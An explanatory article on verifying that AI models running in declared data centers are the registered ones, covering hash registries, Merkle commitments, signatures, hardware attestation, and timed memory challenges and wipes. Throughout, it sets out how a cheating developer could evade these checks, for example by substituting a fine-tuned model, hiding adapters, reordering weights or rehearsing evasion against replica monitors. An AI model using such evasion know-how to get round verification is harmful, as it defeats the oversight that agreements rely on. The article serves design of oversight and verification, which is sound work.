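# Verifying the Identity and Lineage of AI Models Running in Declared Facilities

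## What has to be verified, and who is checking whom

Verifying the identity and lineage of AI models means checking, from outside, that the models a developer runs in its data centers are the ones it has declared, and that it made them the way it says it did. The field is new and draws on arms control, cryptography and machine learning. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 explicitly about verifying the most advanced AI. Verification becomes necessary once governments or companies agree to limit some kind of AI development. They might, for example, limit automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building the next AI system. A developer bound by such a limit could appear to comply while secretly training a stronger model on the same chips in the same building.

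In the literature, the prover is the party that owns the facility and makes claims about its models, and the verifier is the party that checks those claims. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a rival state, an international body, a regulator or an auditor. A declared facility is a data center whose existence and use the prover has reported and opened to checks. Finding secret data centers is a separate problem.

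### How one model becomes another

An AI model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of arithmetic operations, and weights, the numbers used in those operations. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Inference is running the model on an input to get an output. A language model usually needs one run through the network, called a forward pass, for each word or piece of a word it produces.

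Training is the search for good weights. It starts from random numbers or from the weights of an existing model. At each step the computers run the model on a batch of data, measure its error, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t), B(t))

Here w(t) is the weights after t steps, B(t) is the batch, L is the error and η is the step size. Developers use more elaborate update rules with the same general form. The final weights therefore depend on the starting weights, the settings, and every batch and the order in which the batches were used. This whole chain is the model's lineage. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they don't lose the run if it crashes. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run it as a standalone model.

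Pretraining, the first and usually largest phase, fits the model to a huge body of text and other data. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, selected dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and weight updates make high-scoring behavior more likely. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. This transfers ability without transferring weights, so the imitator can have a different architecture and unrelated starting weights. Here, a successor is any model that a developer made from an earlier model or with its help.

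A developer can also use a model on its own projects without releasing it. Outsiders cannot query a model deployed internally like this. What the model can do depends partly on its scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code around it. For this reason, Cankaya suggests in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that an agreement should cover scaffolds as well as models, and that developers should need approval even for internal-only deployment.

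### Three claims and three ways to cheat

Suppose a facility declares a model, M1, and its successor, M2. An automated research system, made up of many copies of M2 in a scaffold that lets them write code and run experiments, trains a third model, M3, from M2's weights. The agreement forbids this without prior review. M1 and M2 are registered models, meaning the prover has committed to their weights by recording a hash of each model's weight file (a short string computed from the file) in a registry that the verifier can consult.

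The verifier wants to confirm that the facility is running the declared model (identity), that the prover made that model as declared (lineage), and that the facility is running no other model (completeness).

In the test case "substitution", the prover reports that M2 is answering requests when M3 is answering them. If M3 is a fine-tuned version of M2, it has the same architecture and number of weights, so it takes up the same memory and runs at about the same speed. A verifier who only counts chip-hours would find that they match the prover's report.

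In "false ancestry", the prover declares M3 and commits to its true weights, but falsely claims that human staff fine-tuned it from M1. The declared M3 is the model that runs, so its identity is correct, but a rule about automated research also depends on how M3 was made. M2 may have supplied M3's starting weights or some of its training text. It may also have only written the training code and chosen the experiments, in which case M3 could have started from random weights and contain nothing copied from M2. A verifier would then have to look for evidence in the records of the work, because M3's weights may hold none.

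In the "hidden model" case, M1 and M2 run as declared, while M3 runs beside them on chips that the prover has reported as idle or busy with something else. M1 and M2 pass every test. Substitution also breaks completeness, since M3 is undeclared in both cases, but it gives the verifier a false statement to test, which a hidden model does not necessarily do.

Baker and colleagues distinguish two tasks, making sure that declarations about the use of computing power are accurate and making sure that there are no undeclared uses. Identity and lineage claims belong to the first task because they concern the accuracy of declared inference and declared training, respectively. Completeness claims belong to the second. The second task also covers clusters of chips that the prover never declared, whether in a known data center or elsewhere, but only those inside a declared facility are relevant here.

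Baker and colleagues add the task of testing whether honestly declared models have the properties the rules require. Such a test means little unless the model's identity has been verified. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list ensuring that the correct model is evaluated as one of the main difficulties of testing another country's AI, and propose to show that the weights and code under test are the same as those in deployment or training. Even when all three claims are true, a violation is still possible. M2 could be registered, honestly described and the only model running in the building, and still be used for forbidden research. Cankaya treats the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect, and argues that a system able to detect it by recomputing the facility's work would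 also detect unapproved models and covert training.

A prover who wants to cheat will pick the claim that the verifier checks worst. Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. If the verifier would catch a substitution 99 times in 100, a false ancestry 90 times and a hidden model 5 times, the regime's chance of detecting a violation is about 5 percent, and better tests of identity would not raise it. They allow an exception for a prover who spreads small violations over several parts. They also limit their framework to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, and warn that smaller uses may fall within the margin of error. That limit is perhaps tolerable for a ban on large pretraining runs, but it is more worrying for M3, since fine-tuning an existing model can take far less computing than training one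 from scratch.

### Two rival states

Scher and Thiergart examine how the governments of the United States and China would verify each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. Cankaya takes the same setting and makes worst-case assumptions about both sides. The prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and the verifier is another such alliance that would like to use the inspections to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements put each state in both roles at once. Each state then wants to see much more than it shows, and Harack and colleagues regard this tradeoff between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. In Cankaya's design, the two sides share no trusted equipment, because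 each relies only on chips it made and assembled at home.

Against an opponent of that kind, no verifier can make every violation physically impossible. Cankaya therefore borrows a concept from cryptography, Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary, who will cheat only if detection is unlikely. Let G be what the prover expects to gain by cheating, C what it would lose if detected, and p the probability of detection. The prover has reason not to cheat when p × C is greater than G. If the loss would be twenty times the gain, the prover breaks even at a 5 percent chance of detection.

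Random sampling can push p far higher than that with modest computation. Suppose the verifier recomputes one output in every 10,000, chosen at random after the prover has committed to its records, and M3 secretly answers 50,000 requests in M2's place. The chance that at least one of these lands in the sample is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000, or about 99.3 percent. This calculation assumes that recomputing exposes every false output in the sample and that M3's outputs are in the pool being sampled. They are in the pool if M3 is substituted for M2, but a hidden model's outputs are not unless some device records the traffic of every chip. Cankaya proposes tapping the network cables to record it.

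How much an agreement can rely on the covert adversary model depends mostly on G. Since p cannot exceed 1, no amount of checking deters a state that expects to gain more from M3 than it would lose if caught. A state might well expect such a gain if it thought M3 would build M4 and M4 would build M5. Cankaya also concedes that a prover can rehearse its evasion in secret on a replica of the monitoring equipment and attempt it for real only once it works reliably.

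A failed check may result from cheating, a bit that flipped in memory, or a fault in the verifier's own software. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even one false alarm per million checks would produce several alarms daily. Treating every alarm as a treaty violation would wreck the agreement, but dismissing them all would let a cheater pass off violations as errors. He proposes measuring the usual errors beforehand and agreeing on a procedure that requires more and more disclosure until the mismatch is attributed to either error or malice. He does not specify what that procedure would contain.

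### A regulator and a company at home

A regulator or auditor checking a company in its own country has an easier job. The state can compel documents and testimony, the company has no intelligence service to help it, and both sides can more plausibly trust the same chip maker. Scher and Thiergart think that many of the same mechanisms would work for domestic rules, and say that verification against less capable adversaries needs its own analysis.

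Secrecy complicates inspection even between parties on good terms. The nearest thing to a domestic inspection so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). At Anthropic's invitation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed staff and saw test scores of unreleased models. Anthropic kept the right to redact the published text and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that fuller disclosure would have given competitors a roadmap. METR was studying the pace of research, and it knew the newest models by codenames that Anthropic supplied. A reviewer in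 that position can judge the records it receives but is badly placed to tell whether a company has left a model out of them, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did so.

### When the models do the research

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, says that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". One such release came in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic estimated the 26 percent from its own Slack messages and documents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area in which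 Claude works fully autonomously. It also reported about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its busiest internal platform.

M2 already does much of the work on M3. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic told investors Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that it also runs experiments and generates training data. The company added that it uses each version of Claude to help build the next. An accurate lineage for a new Claude would have to list older versions as contributors to a vast number of small tasks. Banning successors made with AI help would ban every new model, so an agreement would have to set a limit on that help instead, and the verifier would have to measure it.

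The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes METR's November 5 findings, which link the recent acceleration to three unreleased models. These are the strongest models involved, and they finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. Because of redactions, readers must take much of that attribution on trust. The training dates matter more to a verifier than the size of the speed-up, because with three new models in about four months, a two-month-old list of declared models may lack the strongest model in the facility.

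Even the developer can find it hard to say which model crossed a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared this threshold met on November 10, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

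On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a restriction very close to the running example. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the skeptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic alone draws the line between permitted and forbidden work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported in September, though, that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. Those evaluators would need to establish when training ended, which model the research agents ran during the following two weeks, and whether the new model was in use anywhere else. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt from the wait, so the new model may be running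 legitimately from the first day. Finding its weights in a chip's memory would therefore not prove a breach, and the evaluators would also have to find out what the model was being used for.

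## Registering a model by the hash of its weights

A codename, like those Anthropic supplied to METR, is a poor way to identify a model because the developer can reassign the name to different weights without outsiders noticing. A registry of hashes avoids this because each entry is computed from the weights. Each hash must be short, reveal nothing about the weights, and correspond to only one model.

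### Hashes, commitments and trees

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes. It mixes each block of the file into a running result, so changing a single bit anywhere gives an unrelated digest. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, name two properties that make such a function secure. It must be hard to find an input that gives a chosen digest, and hard to find two inputs that give the same digest. The second property matters more here, because a cheating prover makes both files and would want M2 and M3 to share a digest, so that it could register one and run the other. With a 256-bit digest, the best general attack for finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, or some ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

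A bare digest still leaks something. If the verifier suspects that the prover is running a published model, or has stolen a copy of M2, it can hash its own copy and compare. A salted commitment prevents this. The prover picks a long random string r, the salt, joins it to the weights w, and publishes

c = H(r ‖ w)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. To open the commitment, the prover reveals r and w to the checker, who recomputes c. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses the scheme for training data, credits the salt with hiding the content and the difficulty of finding collisions with binding the prover to it. A salt also has a drawback. Two commitments to the same weights under different salts look unrelated, so the prover has to keep one salt per model and supply it to whatever device makes the comparison.

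Opening this commitment would mean handing over the whole model, but a Merkle tree lets the prover open a small part instead. For a model with 405 billion weights at two bytes each, or 810 GB, the prover cuts the weights into about 810,000 pieces of 1 MB and hashes each piece together with its position number and a salt. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. The prover then hashes each pair of neighboring leaves, which gives about 405,000 new hashes, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains after 20 rounds. Only the root goes into the registry. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training that a customer has outsourced, also puts position numbers in the leaves. Without them, a prover could pass off a genuine piece as coming from a different part of the model.

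To prove that one piece belongs to the registered model, the prover supplies the piece, its salt, and the neighboring hash at each of the 20 levels. The verifier hashes the piece with its salt, combines the result with the neighboring hash at each level, and compares the final hash with the root. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

The opened piece still exposes 1 MB of secret weights to whoever checks it. Smaller pieces expose less but require a larger hash tree. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from secure hardware, cuts weights into 4 KB blocks and reports that the tree adds about 0.8 percent to storage. In *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for proving the computations of models that score other models' answers, auditors see the values of certain polynomials for each request and never receive the full checkpoint.

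Hashing a model takes very little time compared with training it. Tinfoil packaged and hashed a 554 GB model in 13 minutes and 25 seconds. At that rate, the 810 GB model would take about 20 minutes. Gan and Ghodsi hash weights directly on the AI chip and report speeds up to 269 times those of an ordinary processor. Developers also have their own reason to hash checkpoints regularly, because doing so can expose tampering. Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's internal models.

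The number of pieces a verifier must open depends on how widely the prover has changed the model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so almost any piece would reveal it. A prover who alters only 1 percent of the pieces would have a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of passing 100 random checks, and a less than 1 percent chance of passing 500. These figures assume that the pieces come from the model in use. A prover could instead supply pieces from an unaltered copy kept on disk for inspections, and ruling that out requires a separate check of the chips' memory.

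### Equal and unequal hashes

If two files give the same hash under the same salt, they contain the same weights, for all practical purposes. If the hashes differ, at least one bit differs, and nothing follows about behavior. A small network shows why. Suppose it computes

y = 3·max(0, 2x) + 5·max(0, x − 1)

The two "max" terms are its hidden units, intermediate results that the network adds up. Swapping them changes the order of the numbers in the file, and so the hash, but y stays the same for every x. In general, for weight matrices W1 and W2, an activation function σ applied to each unit separately, and any reordering P,

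W2 · σ(W1 · x) = (W2 · Pᵀ) · σ(P · W1 · x)

A layer with 1,000 hidden units has more than 10^2,500 possible orderings. Reordering the units leaves the model the same, except that on real chips, adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. A registry could require provers to sort the units by an agreed rule, but sorting would not expose every disguised copy. In the network above, doubling all the numbers inside a "max" and halving the one in front of it also leaves y unchanged.

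A small fine-tune that turns M2 into M3 changes both the hash and the behavior. The harmless reshuffle and the forbidden successor look the same in the registry, because neither hash has a match. The verifier therefore has to treat any unknown hash as a new model until the prover explains it, and then check the explanation.

This makes the hash strong against substitution if the verifier can access the weights actually in use, because M3's weights will not match M2's root. It does almost nothing against false ancestry, because the prover can register M3's true hash and still claim any parents for it. Gan and Ghodsi's system can partly address this when a developer fine-tunes some layers and freezes the rest, because it can compute a separate digest for each layer. If the prover claims that M3 came from M1, but M3's frozen layers match M2's and not M1's, the claim is almost certainly false.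 A careful cheat would erase the match by reordering the hidden units first. A hidden model never enters the registry, so the verifier has no registered hash to compare.

### Copies, parts and combinations

Developers rarely run the exact file that came out of training, so a registry with one hash per model would constantly raise false alarms at compliant facilities.

The simplest false alarms occur because two programs can save the same weights in a different order, which changes the hash. A canonical format prevents this. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for settling disputes over a model's outputs, sorts the arrays of weights by name, hashes each one with its number type, shape and layout, and combines the hashes in a tree. It builds a second tree for the sequence of operations. A registry needs this too, because the same weights in a different architecture compute something else.

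Sharding, or splitting a model across chips, causes a similar mismatch. If the 810 GB model is split evenly over 16 chips, each holds about 51 GB, and the hash of that share appears nowhere in the registered tree. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for chips that log hashes of the weights they hold, Shavit (2023) notes that different training programs also keep the weights in different regions of memory. He suggests recording the program along with the memory contents, so that inspectors can work out the layout later, or having a trusted server approve in advance only code that stores the weights in a fixed region. The prover can also register the splitting plan with the hash of each share, and the verifier can check a few of them by rebuilding those shares from the registered weights. Labeling weights by their place in the model instead of their place in a file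 helps too. *VRMaaS* does this by hashing together the model's name, the layer, and the role and shape of the weights.

Quantization is harder because it changes the weights themselves, rounding them to fewer bits so that the model runs faster and takes less memory. At four bits per weight, the 810 GB model shrinks to a little over 200 GB, and the original's hash tree cannot be used to check it. Cankaya lists the exact weights in the deployed quantization format among the things needed to replay a computation exactly, so registering only the original is not enough. The registry also needs an entry for the quantized copy and another for the conversion, which records the parent's root, the copy's root, the conversion program and its settings.

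The verifier can then test the conversion by sampling. With simple rounding, a 1 MB piece of the parent holds 500,000 weights and becomes roughly 250 KB of the copy. The prover opens both pieces, and a checking device rounds the first and compares the result with the second. Some methods instead choose each rounding based on sample data and the errors in neighboring weights, so the device has to rerun a whole layer with the same data. Both checks catch a prover who registers a compressed M3 as a compressed M2, which a statement of origin alone would not.

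Merged models can use the same remedy. A developer can make a new model by averaging two old ones, weight by weight:

w_new = a · w_1 + (1 − a) · w_2

For a merged model, the registry records both parents and the mixing coefficient a, and the verifier recomputes sampled pieces of the merged weights. A verifier who relies on counting chip-hours would not notice a merge among ordinary requests, because merging takes only about three arithmetic operations per weight, compared with roughly two for a forward pass that produces one word.

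Adapters are more dangerous than any of these, because they cause a false match. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a large model without altering its file. It usually replaces a weight matrix W with W + B·A, where B and A are long, thin matrices. A 16,384 by 16,384 matrix has about 268 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 524,000, or 0.2 percent as many. M3 might be M2 with an adapter, and a verifier who hashed only the large file would find that it matched the declared M2. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) avoids this by computing one digest over the base model and its adapter together. A facility with many adapters could instead register each one separately and log which combination handled each request. Ten adapters that can be switched on and off independently allow 1,024 combinations, each of which would otherwise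 need its own digest.

A 60-day training run that saves a checkpoint every three hours produces 480 models, each with its own root. The roots fit in about 15 KB, but the prover must also keep some 390 TB of weights, because nobody can open a root without the weights it was computed from. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes reusing the unchanged branches of the tree when registering a new version. This saves work when fine-tuning changes only a few layers, but very little in a full training run.

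Reviewing 480 models by hand would be impractical, so registering a checkpoint has to be separate from approving it for use. Under Cankaya's sample rules, the developer commits to every checkpoint, and to the training data used along the way, with at least one independent governing body. Approval comes later, and only for systems the developer wants to deploy. Reinforcement learning complicates this separation because the model constantly performs tasks with weights that are newer than the last registered checkpoint. An agreement would have to permit those runs as part of a declared training job and limit what the outputs may be used for. Otherwise, M3 could do forbidden research while officially still in training.

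### Prompts, tools and memory

M2 may become a much better researcher, with every hash unchanged, if its developer gives it a better search tool, more time to reason, or notes from earlier experiments, or runs fifty copies that check one another's work. A developer barred from training M3 could get part of the improvement it wanted this way, and a registry of weights would not show it.

Cankaya proposes that developers commit to scaffolds as they do to checkpoints, along with "everything else used for elicitation & inference" (elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability). The code, the standing instructions to the model, the list of tools, and settings such as the limit on reasoning length are fixed, so they are easy to hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* goes further by tying the model, inputs, standing instructions and output together in one signed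 statement, so nobody can swap the instructions afterwards. Salting matters more for these small files than for weights, because a rival can guess a short prompt and test the guess against an unsalted hash.

Memory is harder to register, since an agent's notes change with every task. A prover could commit to the starting state and then keep a log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. It could not rewrite an old entry undetected, because every later hash would change. The log would still not reveal a model reached through a tool. If one of M2's tools sends questions to another computer running M3, the registered system has the right weights, instructions and code, but an undeclared model does the reasoning. The registry would need to list what each tool connects to, and someone would need to check the cables.

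Any edit to a scaffold changes its hash, whether it corrects a typo or adds a planning module. Engineers may edit the code many times a day, and an agreement that required approval for each edit would probably not last long. It seems more workable to register every edit automatically and require new capability tests only for major ones. But then the prover decides which edits are major, unless the verifier also reviews a random sample of the minor ones.

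### What a signature adds

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show who vouched for it. To show that, the signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature on the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key made the signature.

Software companies already sign models for ordinary security reasons. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing program lists every file in a model with its hash, including configuration files and the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads). It signs the list and stores the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, recommends this format and suggests hashing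 very large files in portions, much like the pieces of a Merkle tree. It reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025.

Signers can also use Sigstore, a free service that issues short-lived certificates, so they do not have to guard a permanent key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore records each signing event in a public log. A treaty registry could use such a log to store salted commitments. If the verifier kept its own copy, the prover could not backdate or withdraw an entry.

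These tools, though, were built to protect a customer who trusts the developer from a stranger who tampers with the model on the way. Under an agreement, the verifier distrusts the developer, and a valid signature on M3 proves only that the developer vouched for it. CoSAI acknowledges this. In its scheme, users decide whose claims to believe, and stop trusting a signer who turns out to have made a false one. The signature is still useful to a verifier because the prover cannot later disown its declaration. If M3 turns up where the prover signed for M2, the verifier can show a third country the signed statement along with the evidence against it.

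Signatures can cover a model's origin as well as its content. CoSAI wants developers to sign a model again after every retraining, fine-tuning, distillation or quantization, and to state the process and the inputs. Current practice falls short of this. In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, explained that a signature file can currently hold only one kind of claim, so a model with a long history would need tens of files. The planned second version would combine these files into one, including claims that one model is a quantized copy of another. Maruseac also wants to sign datasets and the instruction files that agents read, which should need little new code because the signing program treats a model as a collection of files.

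One draft of the new format puts each signature on its own line, and Maruseac noted that somebody could delete a line. A customer might lose a test score this way, while a verifier of lineage could lose the record that M2 is M3's parent. Hashing all the lines into a single registered root would let the verifier detect the deletion, but no hash can reveal a parent that the prover never recorded.

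## Checking that the registered weights are the ones in memory

A file can match its registered hash while the facility runs a different model. To run a model, a server copies the weights from disk into the memory of its AI chips, and the prover controls the software that does the copying. The verifier can try to check which weights are in memory either by having the hardware sign a statement about what it loaded or by querying the memory directly and timing the responses.

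### How a machine attests to its software

A server starts up by running a chain of programs, each of which loads the next: the firmware on the board, a boot loader, the kernel (the core of the operating system), and finally the program that serves the model. In measured boot, each program hashes the next one before handing over control, and a security chip, usually a trusted platform module (TPM), folds that hash into a running value m:

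m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(next program))

Software can add to m but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every program in the chain and their order. A doctored kernel can't erase its own measurement, because the boot loader recorded it before the kernel ran. Secure boot is stricter, since it refuses to start system software that an approved party has not signed. Baker and colleagues note that this party is normally the hardware maker.

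To check a machine, the verifier sends it a fresh random number. The security hardware signs that number together with m, using a private key that never leaves the hardware. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares m with the value that the agreed software should produce. The random number stops the prover from replaying an old report made when the machine was running M2.

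This report covers only the start-up, and an administrator could interfere with the machine afterwards. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, guards against that. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps all other software out of it, including the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Working inside such enclaves is called confidential computing. GPU confidential computing extends the protection from the main processor to the GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk by Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the GPU's own attestation establishes that the chip is genuine and has the latest security updates.

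The verifier must also link the attestation report to the model's answers. Otherwise the prover could show the verifier an attested machine running M2 while another machine, running M3, does the research. Usually, the enclave creates a key pair, puts the public key in its signed report, and signs every answer with the private key. This works well for a customer, who sees the answers and can reject unsigned ones. But M2's main user here is the prover, whose own research agents would accept unsigned answers from M3.

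Baker and colleagues therefore want chips that issue a signed certificate for every job, identifying the model, the inputs and the outputs. Secure boot that nobody can switch off would keep the prover from skipping or deleting a certificate. A limited version of such certificates already exists as open-source software, but the complete version is still a proposal, and one of its unsolved problems is recognizing weights that the prover has disguised. If the complete version worked, it would expose substitution. It would also help detect false claims about a model's ancestry, because the certificate for a training job could record the code and data used, though not whether a person or M2 wrote the code.

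### Tying the weights to the report

Ordinary attestation does not cover the weights. Tinfoil explains that the hardware measures the enclave at launch, before the server reads the weights from disk. Tinfoil therefore measures the weights' expected hash in advance, along with a program that enforces it.

Tinfoil packs the weights into a read-only disk image and computes the root of a Merkle tree over it. It then writes the root into the kernel's start-up instructions, which the hardware measures, so the signed report covers the root and, through it, every weight. Each time a block is read from the disk, a Linux kernel component called dm-verity checks it against the root and returns an error if they don't match. Android phones have protected their system software this way since 2013. The program that serves the model needs no changes.

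The method also works for secret weights, because the verifier compares the root in the report with the one in the registry and never sees the model. The owner can encrypt the disk and release the key only to the attested enclave. The registry would have to list the root of the disk image, which differs from the root of the bare weights.

Loading a model from a fast drive takes about 80 percent longer with dm-verity, but a server typically loads its model only once, at start-up. It then runs at full speed, because dm-verity does nothing more once the weights are in GPU memory. From that point, the guarantee depends on the attested software. If that software accepts an adapter over the network or can run a training step, the weights in use may stop matching the root hash while the attestation report stays valid. The verifier therefore has to check the code for ways to change the weights, and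 check again after every update.

That task gets easier as the trusted code gets smaller, which is the idea behind Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), research done with the security company Pattern Labs. Most of the software that serves Claude changes often, so the design leaves it untrusted. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip. The loader runs only programs signed by a server, which signs only code that several engineers have reviewed. A TPM measures the loader, and a separate key server releases the decryption key only if the measurement is right. Anthropic described the work as early and said that methods for sharing encrypted memory between the host and the AI chip were not yet well established. Until they were, it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security and the hypervisor.

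The design is meant to protect Anthropic's weights and user data. It ensures that M2's weights can be decrypted only on a machine with the approved loader, but a treaty verifier needs to know that the machine runs only M2, and the developer can approve M3 as well. Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the code and run their own key servers. A verifier with a key server could refuse to release keys for unregistered models, but a prover holding an unencrypted copy of M3 would not need a key. To prevent this, the AI chips would have to reject any work that did not come through the loader.

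A weaker guarantee may be enough for an evaluator whom the company has invited in. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, reports that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs to tie them to specific weights. An evaluator checking the company's 14-day restriction could use such signatures to see which model had answered a given research agent, though any unsigned work would still need an explanation.

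Model size is a further obstacle. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs that run across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. According to the workshop summary a year later, current implementations were still typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Those models would matter most to an agreement on automated research.

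### Timing the answers

A memory challenge relies less on the prover's hardware. Cankaya describes it as a timed question to a machine about the data it holds. If the prover claims that a server has M2 in memory, the verifier's device picks random positions in M2's weights and asks for the numbers stored there. The device records the reply's arrival time and a hash of the reply, so the weights don't have to leave the building. A secure system on site can later check the reply against M2's registered hash tree.

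The timing matters because the prover might have moved M2 to another machine to make room for M3, and be fetching pieces of M2 on request. Reading from a server's own main memory (DRAM) takes about 100 nanoseconds. Fetching the same data from another server over a fast network adds roughly 1 to 2 microseconds, ten to twenty times the local read time. A small read from one of the fastest data-center drives takes about 3 microseconds on average. Cankaya estimates that the delay from a second server would be about ten times the timing noise, provided the reply avoids the operating system's ordinary networking code, which is slow and irregular.

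That estimate has not been tested experimentally. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has shown that a timing device anywhere on the network can tell one server's memory from another's. Most earlier systems put the timer beside the memory. One of them, SAGE, keeps a GPU's processing units so busy with a checksum that the data has to sit in the GPU's own memory. But its timer runs inside an Intel enclave on the same machine, so the verifier again has to trust a chip maker. According to Cankaya, researchers also still need to design a protocol that lets the facility work more or less normally between challenges, and to measure response times from different points in a real network.

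Even a perfect answer proves only that M2 is present. A machine with 2 TB of memory can hold two 810 GB models, so a facility could keep M2 loaded to answer challenges and run its actual workload on M3. An adapter is even easier to hide, because M2's weights stay in place and remain in use.

The verifier can deal with this by having the machine fill its entire memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything else and which the prover cannot compress to free up space. The verifier then challenges random positions. The odds of catching a shortfall follow the same arithmetic as random checks of registered pieces. A prover hiding a model that takes up a fifth of the memory would almost certainly fail within 100 challenges. If it held back only 0.2 percent, about what an adapter might need, the verifier would catch it 86 percent of the time with 1,000 challenges and 99.8 percent of the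 time with 3,000. These figures assume that the verifier knows how much memory the machine has, and that the prover can neither rebuild missing data in time nor fetch it from elsewhere.

A successful fill erases whatever the machine held before, so M2 has to be loaded again afterwards. The prover could reload M3 in the same way, so the wipe would accomplish little unless the verifier also watched the cables. Together, the wipe and the monitoring would work against substitution and hidden models on the machines they cover. A wipe doesn't address false ancestry, since a model with an invented history loads as easily as any other. Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition to network taps. At the AViD workshop, Baker outlined a proposal that would use memory challenges or proofs of erasure as the foundation for establishing what a data center is doing.

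### What the first wipe tests found

Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun testing memory wipes on real hardware. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports the company's results and corrects an earlier version that got the wipe times wrong because it left out part of a security requirement.

The random data can come from outside the machine, but the network is then the bottleneck. At 400 gigabits per second, sending the 500 TB needed to fill a whole rack would take two to three hours. Amodo instead had the machine generate the data from a short seed supplied by the verifier. But a prover could then cheat by keeping only the seed, using the memory for M3, and computing each answer when asked.

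To prevent this, the method makes each value depend on earlier ones. If n is a position and p₁ to p_k are the positions it depends on, the value (or label) to store there is

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(p_k))

To rebuild a deleted label, a prover must first recompute the labels it was computed from, and the ones before those. Let γ be the smallest number of hashes needed to rebuild a missing label, and q the number the prover can compute before the deadline. The wipe is secure if q is smaller than γ. The verifier doesn't need to store the whole pattern, since it can compute in advance the few labels it will ask for.

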